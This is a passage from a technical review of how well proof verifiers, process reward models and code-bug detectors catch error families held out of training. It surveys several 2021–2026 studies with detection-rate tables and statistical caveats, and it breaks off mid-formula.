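A verifier that misses most examples of a held-out family may have failed to generalise, or the family may be hard for every verifier, including those trained on it. These invented detection rates, all at 10% false rejection, show how misleading a held-out score alone can be. A hidden premise is an assumption that a proof uses but never states.

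| Held-out family | Untrained baseline | Size-matched control | Held-out run | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 70% | 95% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Hidden premises | 45% | 60% | 57% | 0.8 |

Training on other families brought most of the possible improvement on hidden premises but very little on slips. An evaluator who saw only the held-out catch rates, 75% for slips and 57% for hidden premises, would wrongly conclude that the verifiers generalise better to slips.

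Most available figures on how hard each error family is to catch come from general language models prompted to check a solution. These models are closer to the untrained baseline than to a trained verifier, but their results give some idea of which families are hard before training.

### Planted errors, family by family

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, provide the cleanest comparison because each of their 95 flawed proofs contains exactly one planted error. The machine-generated proofs cover 15 subjects, including algebra, physics and economics. GPT-5.5 checked them in two ways, both with web search available.

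In holistic judging, the model assesses the whole proof in a single call. The structured method takes a proof written as a series of states, each listing what the proof has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a stated reason, which must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A judge specialising in that kind of reason then decides whether the reason accounts for the entire change.

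| Planted error | Proofs | Caught, structured | Caught, holistic | 95% interval, holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) | 45–77% |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90.0%) | 70–97% |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95.0%) | 19 (95.0%) | 76–99% |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) | 69–99% |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) | 70–100% |

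The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples and rates near 100%. Only hidden premises stand out. Holistic judging caught 62.5% of them, compared with 94% (59 of 63) of the other errors. The remaining four families' rates are too close, and their samples too small, to rank them.

Small samples make the detection rates imprecise, most clearly for the nine circular proofs. A single miss would have lowered the rate from 100% to 89%, and even catching all nine is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Reliably telling a 90% detection rate from a 95% one takes about 430 proofs in each family. PRMBench is large enough, but its circular category contains redundant loops instead of proofs that assume their conclusion.

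The two methods differ mainly on hidden premises. Overall, the structured method caught 12 errors that holistic judging missed, and the reverse happened once. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted that the structured method would do better on hidden premises and fabricated citations, but on citations the difference was only two proofs.

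The earlier proof that misapplied the inequality of means shows why the structured layout might help. The proof assumes that x is positive without saying so, and someone reading it in ordinary prose has to notice the omission. The structured layout requires a new entry for "x is positive", which the problem doesn't justify because it allows any nonzero x. So hidden premises are hard to catch partly because of how the model reads the proof, and changing the checking prompt between runs could easily change which family looks hardest.

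The same proof has a hidden premise but also misapplies a theorem, so it could be labelled as either family. Holistic judging did far better on misapplied theorems than on hidden premises, so relabelling a few borderline proofs could noticeably change both rates.

The structured method may also just be stricter. The set included 15 correct proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski report no false-rejection rate for them. On a smaller hand-written set, neither method rejected any of the six correct proofs. That is weak reassurance, since a verifier that rejects 30% of correct proofs would still pass all six about 12% of the time.

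### Natural errors in advanced proofs

Results on natural errors are less clear-cut. For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues ran repeated checks with Intern-S2-Preview to remove model-written proofs that were trivial to judge, then had experts mark the remaining 888. Glaring mistakes should therefore be rare. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 112 of the flawed proofs, and Intern-S2-Preview passed 251.

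| Error group | Passed by GPT-5.5 | Passed by Intern-S2-Preview | Reduction with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 11 (9.8%) | 34 (13.5%) | 68% |
| Assumption | 1 (0.9%) | 5 (2.0%) | 80% |
| Reasoning | 74 (66.1%) | 152 (60.6%) | 51% |
| Structural | 25 (22.3%) | 59 (23.5%) | 58% |
| Other | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (0.4%) | none |
| All | 112 | 251 | 55% |

The percentages in the middle columns are shares of each model's misses, not detection rates. If two-thirds of the flawed proofs had reasoning errors, a verifier that caught every type of error at the same rate would also have two-thirds of its misses on reasoning errors. Kong and colleagues do not give the number of flawed proofs in each group, so readers cannot calculate the detection rates.

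Of the 271 failed proofs sorted in a separate experiment, about 39% had reasoning errors and 7% had structural ones, well below the shares among the misses. If the 888 proofs had a similar mix, reasoning and structural errors would be harder to catch than the rest. But a wider range of models wrote the 888, and the selection process favoured plausible proofs, so their mix could be quite different.

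The last column avoids this problem because both models checked the same proofs. GPT-5.5 missed fewer flaws in all four named groups, with the smallest improvement on reasoning errors. That group combines circular arguments with miscalculations, so even this comparison groups errors too coarsely for a held-out test.

Much of the improvement also seems to come from strictness. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and Intern-S2-Preview rejected 17. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the 95 to excessive strictness, often over conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation. Averaged over four runs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs and 21.1% of valid ones, while Intern-S2-Preview rejected 38.7% and 4.8%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for each verifier. If the bell-curve model holds, the two verifiers are about equally good at telling invalid proofs from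 valid ones, and GPT-5.5 has a lower threshold for rejection.

When Kong and colleagues also required a model's explanation to match the experts' account of the flaw, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or inadequate explanation.

The mistakes a verifier makes when writing proofs may not predict which error families it misses when checking them. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had structural errors, but as a checker it passed 25 proofs with such errors. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that can avoid an error cannot necessarily spot it in someone else's proof. The two counts come from different sets of proofs, so they don't establish how large the mismatch is.

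The writing and checking tests shared 31 problems, which allow a more direct comparison. Across 11 models, better proof writers also rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with the score that balances the two (0.21).

### Flaws that a verifier identifies but lets through

A model can also find a flaw and still pass the proof. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on more than 1,300 proofs, which five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Experts and judges scored each proof from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

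These rates are not split by type of flaw, but individual cases show how judges scored particular flaws. One problem concerned the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, which has a vertex for each region of the original drawing. The construction needs the original graph to be connected. Experts gave 0.5 to proofs that never made this assumption, but a Claude judge gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure. The judge's published comments don't mention connectedness, so it probably missed the flaw.

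In other runs, the judges' critiques identified serious flaws, but the judges still gave passing or overly generous scores. Training on more examples of the flaw may not fix this, because the judge already found it. The remedy is to change how the judge turns its critique into a score.

In a study of high-school mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro also misjudged how heavily to penalize errors. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), models graded 224 real exam answers using a reference solution and a marking scheme. The study examined 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was at least two points off. In 26 of these, the disagreement was over the size of the penalty. Often the model gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation error, where the marking scheme gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about logical gaps, and the remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual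 formatting.

GPT-5.5 caught 95% of the planted arithmetic errors in the 95-proof set, so calculation errors looked like one of the easier families. In the exam study, calculation errors contributed to the largest group of misgraded answers, because the model had to decide how many points to deduct for them. An evaluator who mixes pass-or-fail verdicts with partial-credit grades could therefore get two different rankings of the error families by difficulty from the same verifier.

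### Effects of the prompt, subject and author

Differences between families can also come from the test materials. The Olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues illustrates this, although it has no detection rates by family. Its 48 hand-altered solutions contain 71 planted errors, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 computational slips. Each solution gets one overall grade, so when a solution contains more than one error, a wrong grade does not show which error the model missed.

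The study shows that a verifier's strictness can depend heavily on the information in its prompt. With a reference solution and marking scheme, one version of DeepSeek-V3.2 graded proofs 2.1 points too high on average, on a scale of 0 to 7. Without them, it graded 2.8 points too low. The same change moved one version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 1.3 points too high to 0.4 too low. If an evaluator had reference solutions for only some families, errors in the others could appear easier to catch just because the verifier graded those proofs more harshly.

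The mathematical subject has a similar effect. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, which used a scale of 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, while DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 lower. If most of the unjustified steps in a test came from combinatorics and most of the slips from complex analysis, a judge with both biases would appear worse at catching unjustified steps than slips, even if the two were equally hard to catch. Every family should therefore have a similar mix of subjects.

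How often a judge misgrades a solution also depends on who wrote it. For a comparison set, Mao and colleagues had language models imitate students and write 224 solutions to the same 14 problems. Human experts graded both sets the same way. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge misgraded by at least two points.

| Judge | Model-written solutions | Student solutions |
|---|---|---|
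| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on student work. Two human graders who independently marked 50 of the student answers never differed by two points or more, so ambiguity in the marking scheme is unlikely to be the main cause. Messy presentation doesn't explain much either. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in a standard format without changing the reasoning, and the grades for 64 of them were still off by at least two points. Research from March 2026 similarly found that changes of style have little effect on PRMs, but that PRMs differ in which corruptions of meaning they miss.

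The gap may still partly reflect different mistakes, since the students and the models didn't have to make the same ones. Ospanov and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in the Olympiad study, where models agreed somewhat less with the correct grades when people had planted the errors than when a model had. This difference alone could make a family of human mistakes look harder than a family of machine-written ones in a held-out test.

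### Which orderings recur

The most consistent pattern is that verifiers find it harder to notice something missing than something false, although no single piece of evidence for this is strong. Holistic judging was much worse on hidden premises than on any other planted error. In AdvancedMathBench, 84% to 88% of the flawed proofs that the two models passed had reasoning or structural errors, which include unjustified leaps and missing cases. The judge in the graph example overlooked a missing condition, and Gemini 3 Pro was too lenient about logical gaps in students' work.

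Assumption errors, the group in AdvancedMathBench most like hidden premises, are an exception. They accounted for only 1 of GPT-5.5's misses and 5 of Intern-S2-Preview's. This may be because the group includes assumptions stated openly. A proof that begins "let x be positive" is easier to check against the problem than one that relies on x being positive without stating it. Alternatively, the set may have contained few assumption errors.

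Circular arguments are hard to place in the ordering. The perfect score on nine planted examples suggests that they are easy to catch, but circularity takes very different forms. The experts in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues criticised one proof that digressed for several paragraphs and then assumed what it had to prove. A reader could catch that by comparing the proof's ending with the claim. Another proof was not allowed to use the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. It never named the theorem, but it used the equivalent fact that the nth prime is roughly n log n. A verifier that doesn't know the two are equivalent could check every line and find no error. The published cases include the experts' comments but not the judges' scores, so they don't show which form the models missed more often.

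GPT-5.5 easily caught slips and misapplied theorems when someone planted a single clear example in a proof. If the untrained baseline does as well, training can add little, and the carry-over ratio won't mean much. An evaluator should therefore measure the baseline on every family before starting the held-out runs, and find harder examples for the families where it already does well.

The evaluator can select those harder examples with a different model, then measure the baseline on them. They should not be the examples that the baseline missed, because its detection rate on those would be zero by construction, and a second attempt by the same model would probably catch some of them without any training.

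## Results with whole error types held out

A search found no PRM or proof verifier tested with circular arguments or misapplied lemmas held out, though such a test may exist. The direct results it found concern arithmetic, computer code, dialogue and grammar. In several of them, the "new" errors closely resemble the training errors, and none includes a size-matched control.

### Near misses on logic and proofs

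Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built training data that would suit the test well. They start from a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has checked, and corrupt one step. The prover then recomputes everything after that step from the corrupted state. For most kinds of error, it also confirms that the corrupted step does not follow from the steps before it. Some corruptions break the order of dependence between steps, for instance by creating a loop, which is close to a circular argument. Each flawed chain is paired with a correct one and has a known error type, so removing one type and retraining would take little extra work.

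Chi and Wang mainly tested whether PRMs trained on this data could pick the best of eight answers to logic problems. Compared with the untrained baseline, the average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Training on 20,000 of the logic examples also raised the Llama model's F1 score on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, from 4.1 to 19.2, so some of what it learned carried over. But 19.2 is a low score (PathFinder-PRM averaged 69.5), and neither test held out an error type.

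*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a verifier trained to judge proofs in ordinary prose. Its developers sorted the test set's 97 flawed proofs by hand into three error types, and their 8-billion-parameter verifier beat its base model on all three. This comparison breaks down results by error type but does not test the verifier on types held out of training. It also covers only flawed proofs, so the gains could come entirely from the verifier rejecting more proofs of any kind.

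### Wrong values in arithmetic

Goel and colleagues left out each error type in turn, so their experiment is the closest match to the design described earlier. A program used 12 templates to generate 500 word problems, each with a solution of two to four steps. It then made 900 flawed solutions, about 180 for each error type, by replacing the result of one step and recalculating the later steps from the wrong value.

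Suppose 12 boxes at £15 each cost £180, and a 20% discount reduces the price to £144. An off-by-one error changes 180 to 181. Using the wrong operator, 12 + 15, gives 27, and a magnitude error gives 1,800. With a wrong percentage base, the solution keeps 20% of the price instead of 80%. The fifth type, a wrong unit, would appear in a problem about time, such as hours instead of minutes.

The linear probe was a logistic regression, and the language model's weights stayed fixed. The table shows the probe's AUROC on each error type when only the other four types were in the training data. The last row comes from ordinary cross-validation with all five types in the training data.

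| Held-out type | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| Wrong operator | 0.991 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Wrong unit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten times too large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Wrong percentage base | about 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Mean of the five | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
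| All five types in training | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.991 |

Every held-out score is at least 0.916, compared with 0.5 for chance. Off-by-one errors were the hardest type for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which scored slightly lower on percentage errors. The five settings include Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. These two modes share the same weights and their scores agree to three decimal places, so they probably amount to one measurement.

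Holding out an error type lowered AUROC only slightly on average. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for the separate types, weighted by how common each type is. The five types are about equally common here, so the last two rows are roughly comparable, and they differ by 0.001 to 0.027. The probe with an AUROC of 0.916 on off-by-one errors could still miss many of them. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 75% of these errors at a 10% false rejection rate, while an AUROC of 0.992 corresponds to about 98%.

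Goel and colleagues conclude that the probe detects an abstract state of corruption rather than features specific to each error type. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the five types are all subtypes of one family, numerical slips, and no run removed that whole family from training.

The wrong values also leave cues in the text. Multiplying by ten adds a digit, for example, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, size and length can all correlate with the label. In one of their side results, a version of the probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt reached about 0.91 at layer 0, which suggests that these cues are strong. Layer 0 holds only the embedding of each token, before the model has combined any of them, so the average reflects which tokens the text contains but not whether the arithmetic is right.

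That 0.91 came from training on all five types, so it doesn't show that the cues help with a type left out of training. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the scores in the table come from a probe that reads only the last token, and layer 0 scores exactly 0.5 with that probe. The later layers must therefore compute something useful, although it could be a summary of the same cues. Repeating the rotation with the averaged layer-0 probe would show how well the cues alone work on held-out types.

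Goel and colleagues write that they pooled the correct solutions across the splits. If that means the same correct solutions appeared in both training and testing, the scores are too high. The probes have between 2,048 and 4,096 weights and only 500 correct solutions to fit, so they could partly memorise them.

The probe did no better than chance at predicting whether an error would make the model's final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. This matters less for checking proofs, where a false step is a flaw even if the conclusion is correct. The prediction was also difficult because, without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without planted errors, so their answers would often have been wrong anyway.

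For generative verifiers, the larger problem is that the models' output didn't reflect errors that the probe could detect. None of the published measures of uncertainty in that output, such as entropy, detected errors with an AUROC above 0.70. Without extended reasoning, no model used hedging language in any of its 258 attempts. A verifier that has to write a verdict might therefore accept an error that a probe on the same model would catch.

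### Wrong repairs in code

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to fix reported software faults and to write a test for each fix. The test acts as a verifier by running the repaired code and rejecting the repair if any assertion fails. Unlike a proof verifier, it can check what the code does.

The agent first learned by imitating selected repair attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct repairs and for tests that rejected wrong ones. Some of the wrong repairs came from operators, which are fixed rules for altering code, such as by changing a boundary or a value. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote others, and some were the agent's own failed attempts at the same issue.

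Mohsin and colleagues evaluated the agent on 270 issues absent from training, using wrong repairs from four sources. The columns for the three stages show the share of wrong repairs that the agent's tests rejected. The last two columns compare the final agent with the untrained baseline.

| Source of wrong repairs | Untrained baseline | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points | Baseline misses removed |
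|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar operators | 72% | 80% | 91% | 19 | 68% |
| Held-out operators | 64% | 73% | 84% | 20 | 56% |
| Variants from an excluded generator | 58% | 68% | 79% | 21 | 50% |
| Natural wrong repairs by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% | 23 | 47% |

The final agent's rejection rate falls from 91% to 74% as the source becomes less familiar. The untrained baseline's rate falls similarly, from 72% to 51%, although it trained on none of the sources. Much of the decline therefore occurs because the errors from less familiar sources are harder to catch, regardless of training.

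Training helped slightly more on the unfamiliar sources in percentage points, but it removed a smaller share of the baseline's misses. Per 100 wrong repairs from each source, training cut misses from 28 to 9 on the familiar faults, a 68% reduction, and from 49 to 26 on the natural ones, a 47% reduction. A 68% reduction on the natural faults would have been a gain of 33 points instead of 23.

The two readings disagree because the sources start from different levels. A source with only 28 misses can't gain more than 28 points, so counting points favours the harder sources. Counting the share of misses removed treats every miss as equally easy to fix. The 49 natural misses probably include more that no training would fix, so this measure may understate the gains on harder sources. On the signal-detection scale, which gives an answer in between, z(H) rises by 0.76 for familiar operators and by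 0.60 to 0.64 for the other three sources. Detection of unfamiliar errors improves somewhat less, but the gain doesn't keep shrinking from one unfamiliar source to the next.

These numbers aren't enough to calculate a carry-over ratio, which also requires results from a second agent trained with the held-out operators included. If that agent rejected 94% of the faults those operators produce, for example, the ratio would be 20/30, or 0.67. The 91% on familiar operators can't replace that agent's result, because it describes different faults with a different baseline.

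The held-out faults may not have been entirely new either. Training omitted those operators, but Claude Opus 4.8 could write any kind of wrong variant, and some may have contained the same faults. The agent also trained on its own failed repairs, so its training included natural errors, though not from the systems that supplied the ones in the test. The published label for the second row is "held-out fault operators / classes", which doesn't make clear whether any whole class of fault was missing from training.

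The imitation stage raised rejection by 8 to 11 points, nearly half of the total gain, before the agent earned any reward for rejecting a wrong repair. Reinforcement learning then added 11 points on each of the first three sources and 12 on natural repairs. Mohsin and colleagues interpret these similar gains as a sign that the agent learned to tell right from wrong repairs in general. However, reinforcement learning reduced the misses left after imitation by 55% on familiar operators, but by only 41%, 34% and 32% on the other sources.

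On the study's main collection of repairs, training raised the rejection of wrong repairs from 70% to 87.4% and the acceptance of correct ones from 68% to 80%, so greater strictness does not explain the improvement. These rates imply that d′ doubled from about 1.0 to 2.0. Part of the gain may come from learning the very basic skill of writing assertions, since the median test contained none before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards.

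Mohsin and colleagues also compared four sources of wrong variants for training. The second column below gives the share of training issues on which the agent's test caught every variant. The third shows how well the test detected faults generated after it was final.

| Source of training variants | Training issues with every variant caught | Fresh faults caught | Issues repaired on the first try |
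|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators only | 100% | 66% | 40.4% |
| Operators and a weak model | 99% | 71% | 41.1% |
| Operators and a model from the agent's own family | 95% | 78% | 41.9% |
| Operators and a strong model | 88% | 85% | 43.0% |

With stronger generators, training looked less successful, but the agent detected more of the fresh faults. The generator with the most successful training led to the worst detection. The comparison may favour the strong model if it also wrote the fresh faults, because the agent would then have practised on that model's style. The repair rate doesn't depend on the source of the fresh faults, and it also favours stronger generators, though the differences are much smaller.

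A test that catches every fault in a sample could still miss others. If it catches all M independently drawn faults, the 95% upper limit on the share of faults it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/M), or 8.9% for 32 faults and 4.6% for 64. This limit applies only to faults from the same generator, so it doesn't cover a new error family.

Changing the reward improved detection of unfamiliar errors without adding new errors to training. The standard reward gave each assertion credit for catching a wrong variant. Under the changed reward, an assertion also lost credit for rejecting a correct repair. Acceptance of correct repairs rose from 78% to 84%, and rejection of natural wrong repairs produced by other systems rose from 74% to 78%.

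### Unknown error types in dialogue

In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) withheld from training a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the error types in each of three datasets. They then asked each system to identify the type of error in conversations that end with a faulty chatbot reply, such as one that ignores a request or contradicts common sense.

Their own system, SEEED, uses a language model to summarise the conversation. Smaller networks then turn the conversation and summary into numbers. A clustering method groups similar cases, so a withheld error type can appear as a new group before anyone has named it. The table gives average accuracy over the nine combinations of dataset and share of error types withheld.

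| System | Known types | Withheld types |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Phi-4, prompted | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned on known types | 26.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| SEEED | 54.7% | 40.3% |

Fine-tuning Microsoft's language model Phi-4 raised its accuracy by about 13.5 points on known error types and 6.5 points on withheld ones. The researchers chose the withheld types at random, so the two groups should be about equally hard on average. The gain on known types can therefore serve as a rough substitute for the missing control, which gives a carry-over ratio of about one half.

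That ratio makes the result look better than it is, since the fine-tuned model identified only 14% of the withheld errors and random guessing would have identified 10%. The comparison is also flawed because the prompted models saw definitions of every error type, including the withheld ones, but examples of only the known types. For GPT-4o, which had no extra training, "withheld" means only that the prompt gave no example of that error type.

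SEEED did much better, but its clustering method must be given the total number of error types, which nobody could supply when the flaws are unknown. Its average accuracy on withheld types fell from 47% when a quarter of the types were withheld to 36% when three quarters were. Training on fewer types may have made it generalise less well, but the task also became harder because there were more new types to tell apart.

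Systems had to identify the type of error, so a system that noticed an error but chose the wrong type scored zero. Every test conversation contained an error, so Petrak and colleagues could not measure false rejections. They report that the fine-tuned Phi-4 often falsely accepted conversations by answering that it had found no error, even though that answer never appeared in its training data.

### Earlier tests on bugs and grammar

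Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) tested whether a bug detector, Infrared, could find types of bug missing from its training. They collected 99 real bugs in Java programs, sorted them into five types and held out each type in turn. Infrared ranks programs by how suspicious they look, so for a held-out type with n bugs, the researchers counted how many bugs appeared in the top n places. They compared Infrared with GINN and GGNN, which learn to label programs directly as buggy or correct.

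| Held-out bug type | Bugs | Found by Infrared | Found by GINN | Found by GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a null pointer | 35 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Badly formatted number | 16 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Array index out of bounds | 23 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Stack overflow | 14 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| File left open | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 99 | 65 | 17 | 11 |

The test had about ten correct programs for every buggy one. Infrared found 65 bugs among its top-ranked programs, whereas picking the same number of programs at random would have found about 10. GGNN did no better than chance, since flagging as many programs at random as it did would have found about 12.

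Infrared learns how buggy code differs from similar correct code. One null-pointer bug in the paper comes from using a variable before checking whether it is null. Another bug leaves a file open because the command that closes it is placed where an error can cause the program to skip it. These bugs have different consequences, but both come from a misplaced statement.

This resemblance also limits what the test shows. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that every held-out type shared some kind of inconsistency with the training types. They held out the consequence of the bug, such as a file left open, but kept similar mistakes in training. For a proof verifier, the equivalent would be to hold out misapplied lemmas in geometry but train on misapplied lemmas in algebra. The study also has no run with each type included in training, so it can't show how much leaving the type out reduced performance.

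A year earlier, *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) used the same type of bug throughout but varied how the examples were made. Richter and Wehrheim trained one detector on code in which a program had replaced an operator, such as a plus sign or a comparison, with any other at random. They trained another on "strong" swaps, which follow stricter rules and are harder to spot.

| Training bugs | Accuracy on random swaps | Accuracy on strong swaps | Accuracy on real bugs |
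|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 89.0% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Strong swaps | 70.2% | 73.4% | 59.7% |

Each detector did better than the other on the kind of swap it had trained on, and both did poorly on real bugs. The detector trained on strong swaps scored 5.8 points higher on the real bugs, but that test had only 284 examples, so some of the gap could be chance. A detector can evidently lose much of its accuracy when the errors come from a different source, even if they belong to the same family.

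Richter and Wehrheim found a similar pattern with variables used in the wrong place. A detector trained on bugs proposed by a language model located 32.5% of real bugs. After further training on bugs generated by rules, the share of artificial bugs it located rose from 48.5% to 85.1%, but the share of real bugs fell to 24.5%. The test on real bugs had only 118 examples, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

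Mita and Yanaka (2021), in *Do Grammatical Error Correction Models Realize Grammatical Generalization?*, held out specific corrections within a familiar type of error. For instance, a model might learn to change "every dog run" to "every dog runs" and then be tested on "every dog smile". They trained their models from scratch because nobody could tell which corrections a pretrained model had already seen, a problem that affects most held-out tests on language models.

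Corrections were scored with F0.5, which ranges from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to avoiding wrong changes than to finding every error. On simple artificial sentences, scores were 97 to 100 for familiar corrections and 29 to 84 for new ones. On sentences written by language learners, scores were 75 to 88 for familiar corrections and 4 to 12 for new ones.

These scores require the right correction, which a verifier doesn't need to supply. When Mita and Yanaka counted any change where the error was as a detection, the model detected all five types of error in the artificial sentences. It had mostly failed there to choose the right word. They did not run this check on the learners' sentences, where the scores fell furthest.

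The score on correcting "smile" to "smiles" was 44.2 with no training examples of that correction, 48.1 with one and 58.8 with two. A few overlooked circular arguments in a verifier's training data could likewise change the result of a test meant to hold out that error type.

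## When a kind of flaw was missing or rare in training

Developers sometimes leave an error family out of a training set by accident, because their error generator rarely produces it or a filter discards it. The result is an uncontrolled version of the held-out test. Usually nobody has counted the family's remaining examples or trained a size-matched control, so a poor score on that family is hard to interpret. These accidents are still useful evidence because they involve verifiers trained for practical use, including proof verifiers.

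### An error generator with a blind spot

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that PRMs generalise poorly to new errors because they are trained on a fixed set of errors. They therefore train the PRM against a second model, the generator, which learns to produce errors the PRM misses. The generator takes one correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it to be wrong. The PRM reads the problem, the solution so far and a candidate step, and labels the step correct or incorrect.

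| Step the generator wrote | PRM's label | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the PRM both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the solutions come from the training part of MATH. One model trains for five updates while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Half of the solution steps the PRM trains on are correct steps from the original solutions. The other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't forget mistakes the generator has stopped making. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists this kind of forgetting among the common failures of adversarial training.

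A program called the correctness oracle, rather than a person, labels each rewritten step by comparing it with the original. It first checks that the rewrite is a plausible variant, meaning that it is between half and twice as long as the original, is similar in meaning but not identical, and has no more than about a third of the text edited. It then looks for an error by comparing the algebra, substituting numbers, and checking for division by zero, inconsistent units and theorems used without their conditions. The published rule for combining these checks is unclear. Read literally, it counts a step as incorrect only if every check finds a fault, which would almost never happen.

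The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die has faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a probability of 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took their simple average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

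To test the finished PRM, Juneja and colleagues used it to guide four solver models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report that the solvers' accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average than with the strongest competing PRM, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam. Their published scores don't quite match these figures, since the plain average of the differences is about 2.3 points. The gains range from 1.2 to 4.7 points on JEEBench and from 3.7 to 6.4 on OlympiadBench, so the 5.3 figure is probably for OlympiadBench.

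The gains came entirely from unfamiliar benchmarks. On MATH500, which comes from the same dataset as the training problems, the new PRM never beat its strongest competitor. This fits the claim that adversarial training makes a PRM more general, but it doesn't show that the PRM catches novel errors, because a solution to an Olympiad problem can contain the same badly weighted average as the solution to the die problem. The solver's final accuracy also doesn't show which errors the PRM caught, and no run deliberately left an error family out of training.

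Theorems used without their conditions seem to have been one family of errors missing from the PRM's training. Juneja and colleagues found that the PRM repeatedly accepted such errors, and they give two examples.

The first concerns the infinite series whose nth term is (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. It has three negative terms, then five positive, then seven negative, and so on. The solver applied the alternating series test, which requires the sign to change at every term, and concluded that the series converges. It diverges, because each block of equal signs adds up to about 2 in size and the running total keeps swinging. The published comment on this example correctly says that the test does not apply but wrongly calls the series conditionally convergent, which suggests that errors in this family are hard to label.

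In the second example, a, b and c are positive numbers that add up to 3, and the claim is that

a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) ≤ 3/2.

The solver used Jensen's inequality, which here requires x/(1 + x²) to be concave, or curved downwards, for all values a, b and c can take. It is concave only up to √3, and a could be 2. The claim is still true, because 1 + x² is always at least 2x, so each fraction is at most 1/2.

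Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had difficulty producing errors of this kind, perhaps because it was too small. The oracle may also have contributed. Suppose the generator had turned a sound step into the misuse of Jensen's inequality. The reasoning would be wrong but the resulting inequality unchanged, so the oracle would find no fault by comparing the algebra or substituting numbers. Unless its check on theorem conditions caught the error, it would label the step correct and the generator would lose a point. Training would then teach the generator to avoid misapplying lemmas in ways that lead to true statements. Circular arguments were probably scarce too, because the generator rewrites only one step.

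The training includes a safeguard against a generator that keeps repeating a few tricks, but it offers little protection to a rare family. It penalises the generator for straying from the model it started as. The paper proves that, with this penalty, the best policy gives each output a a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(V(a)/τ),

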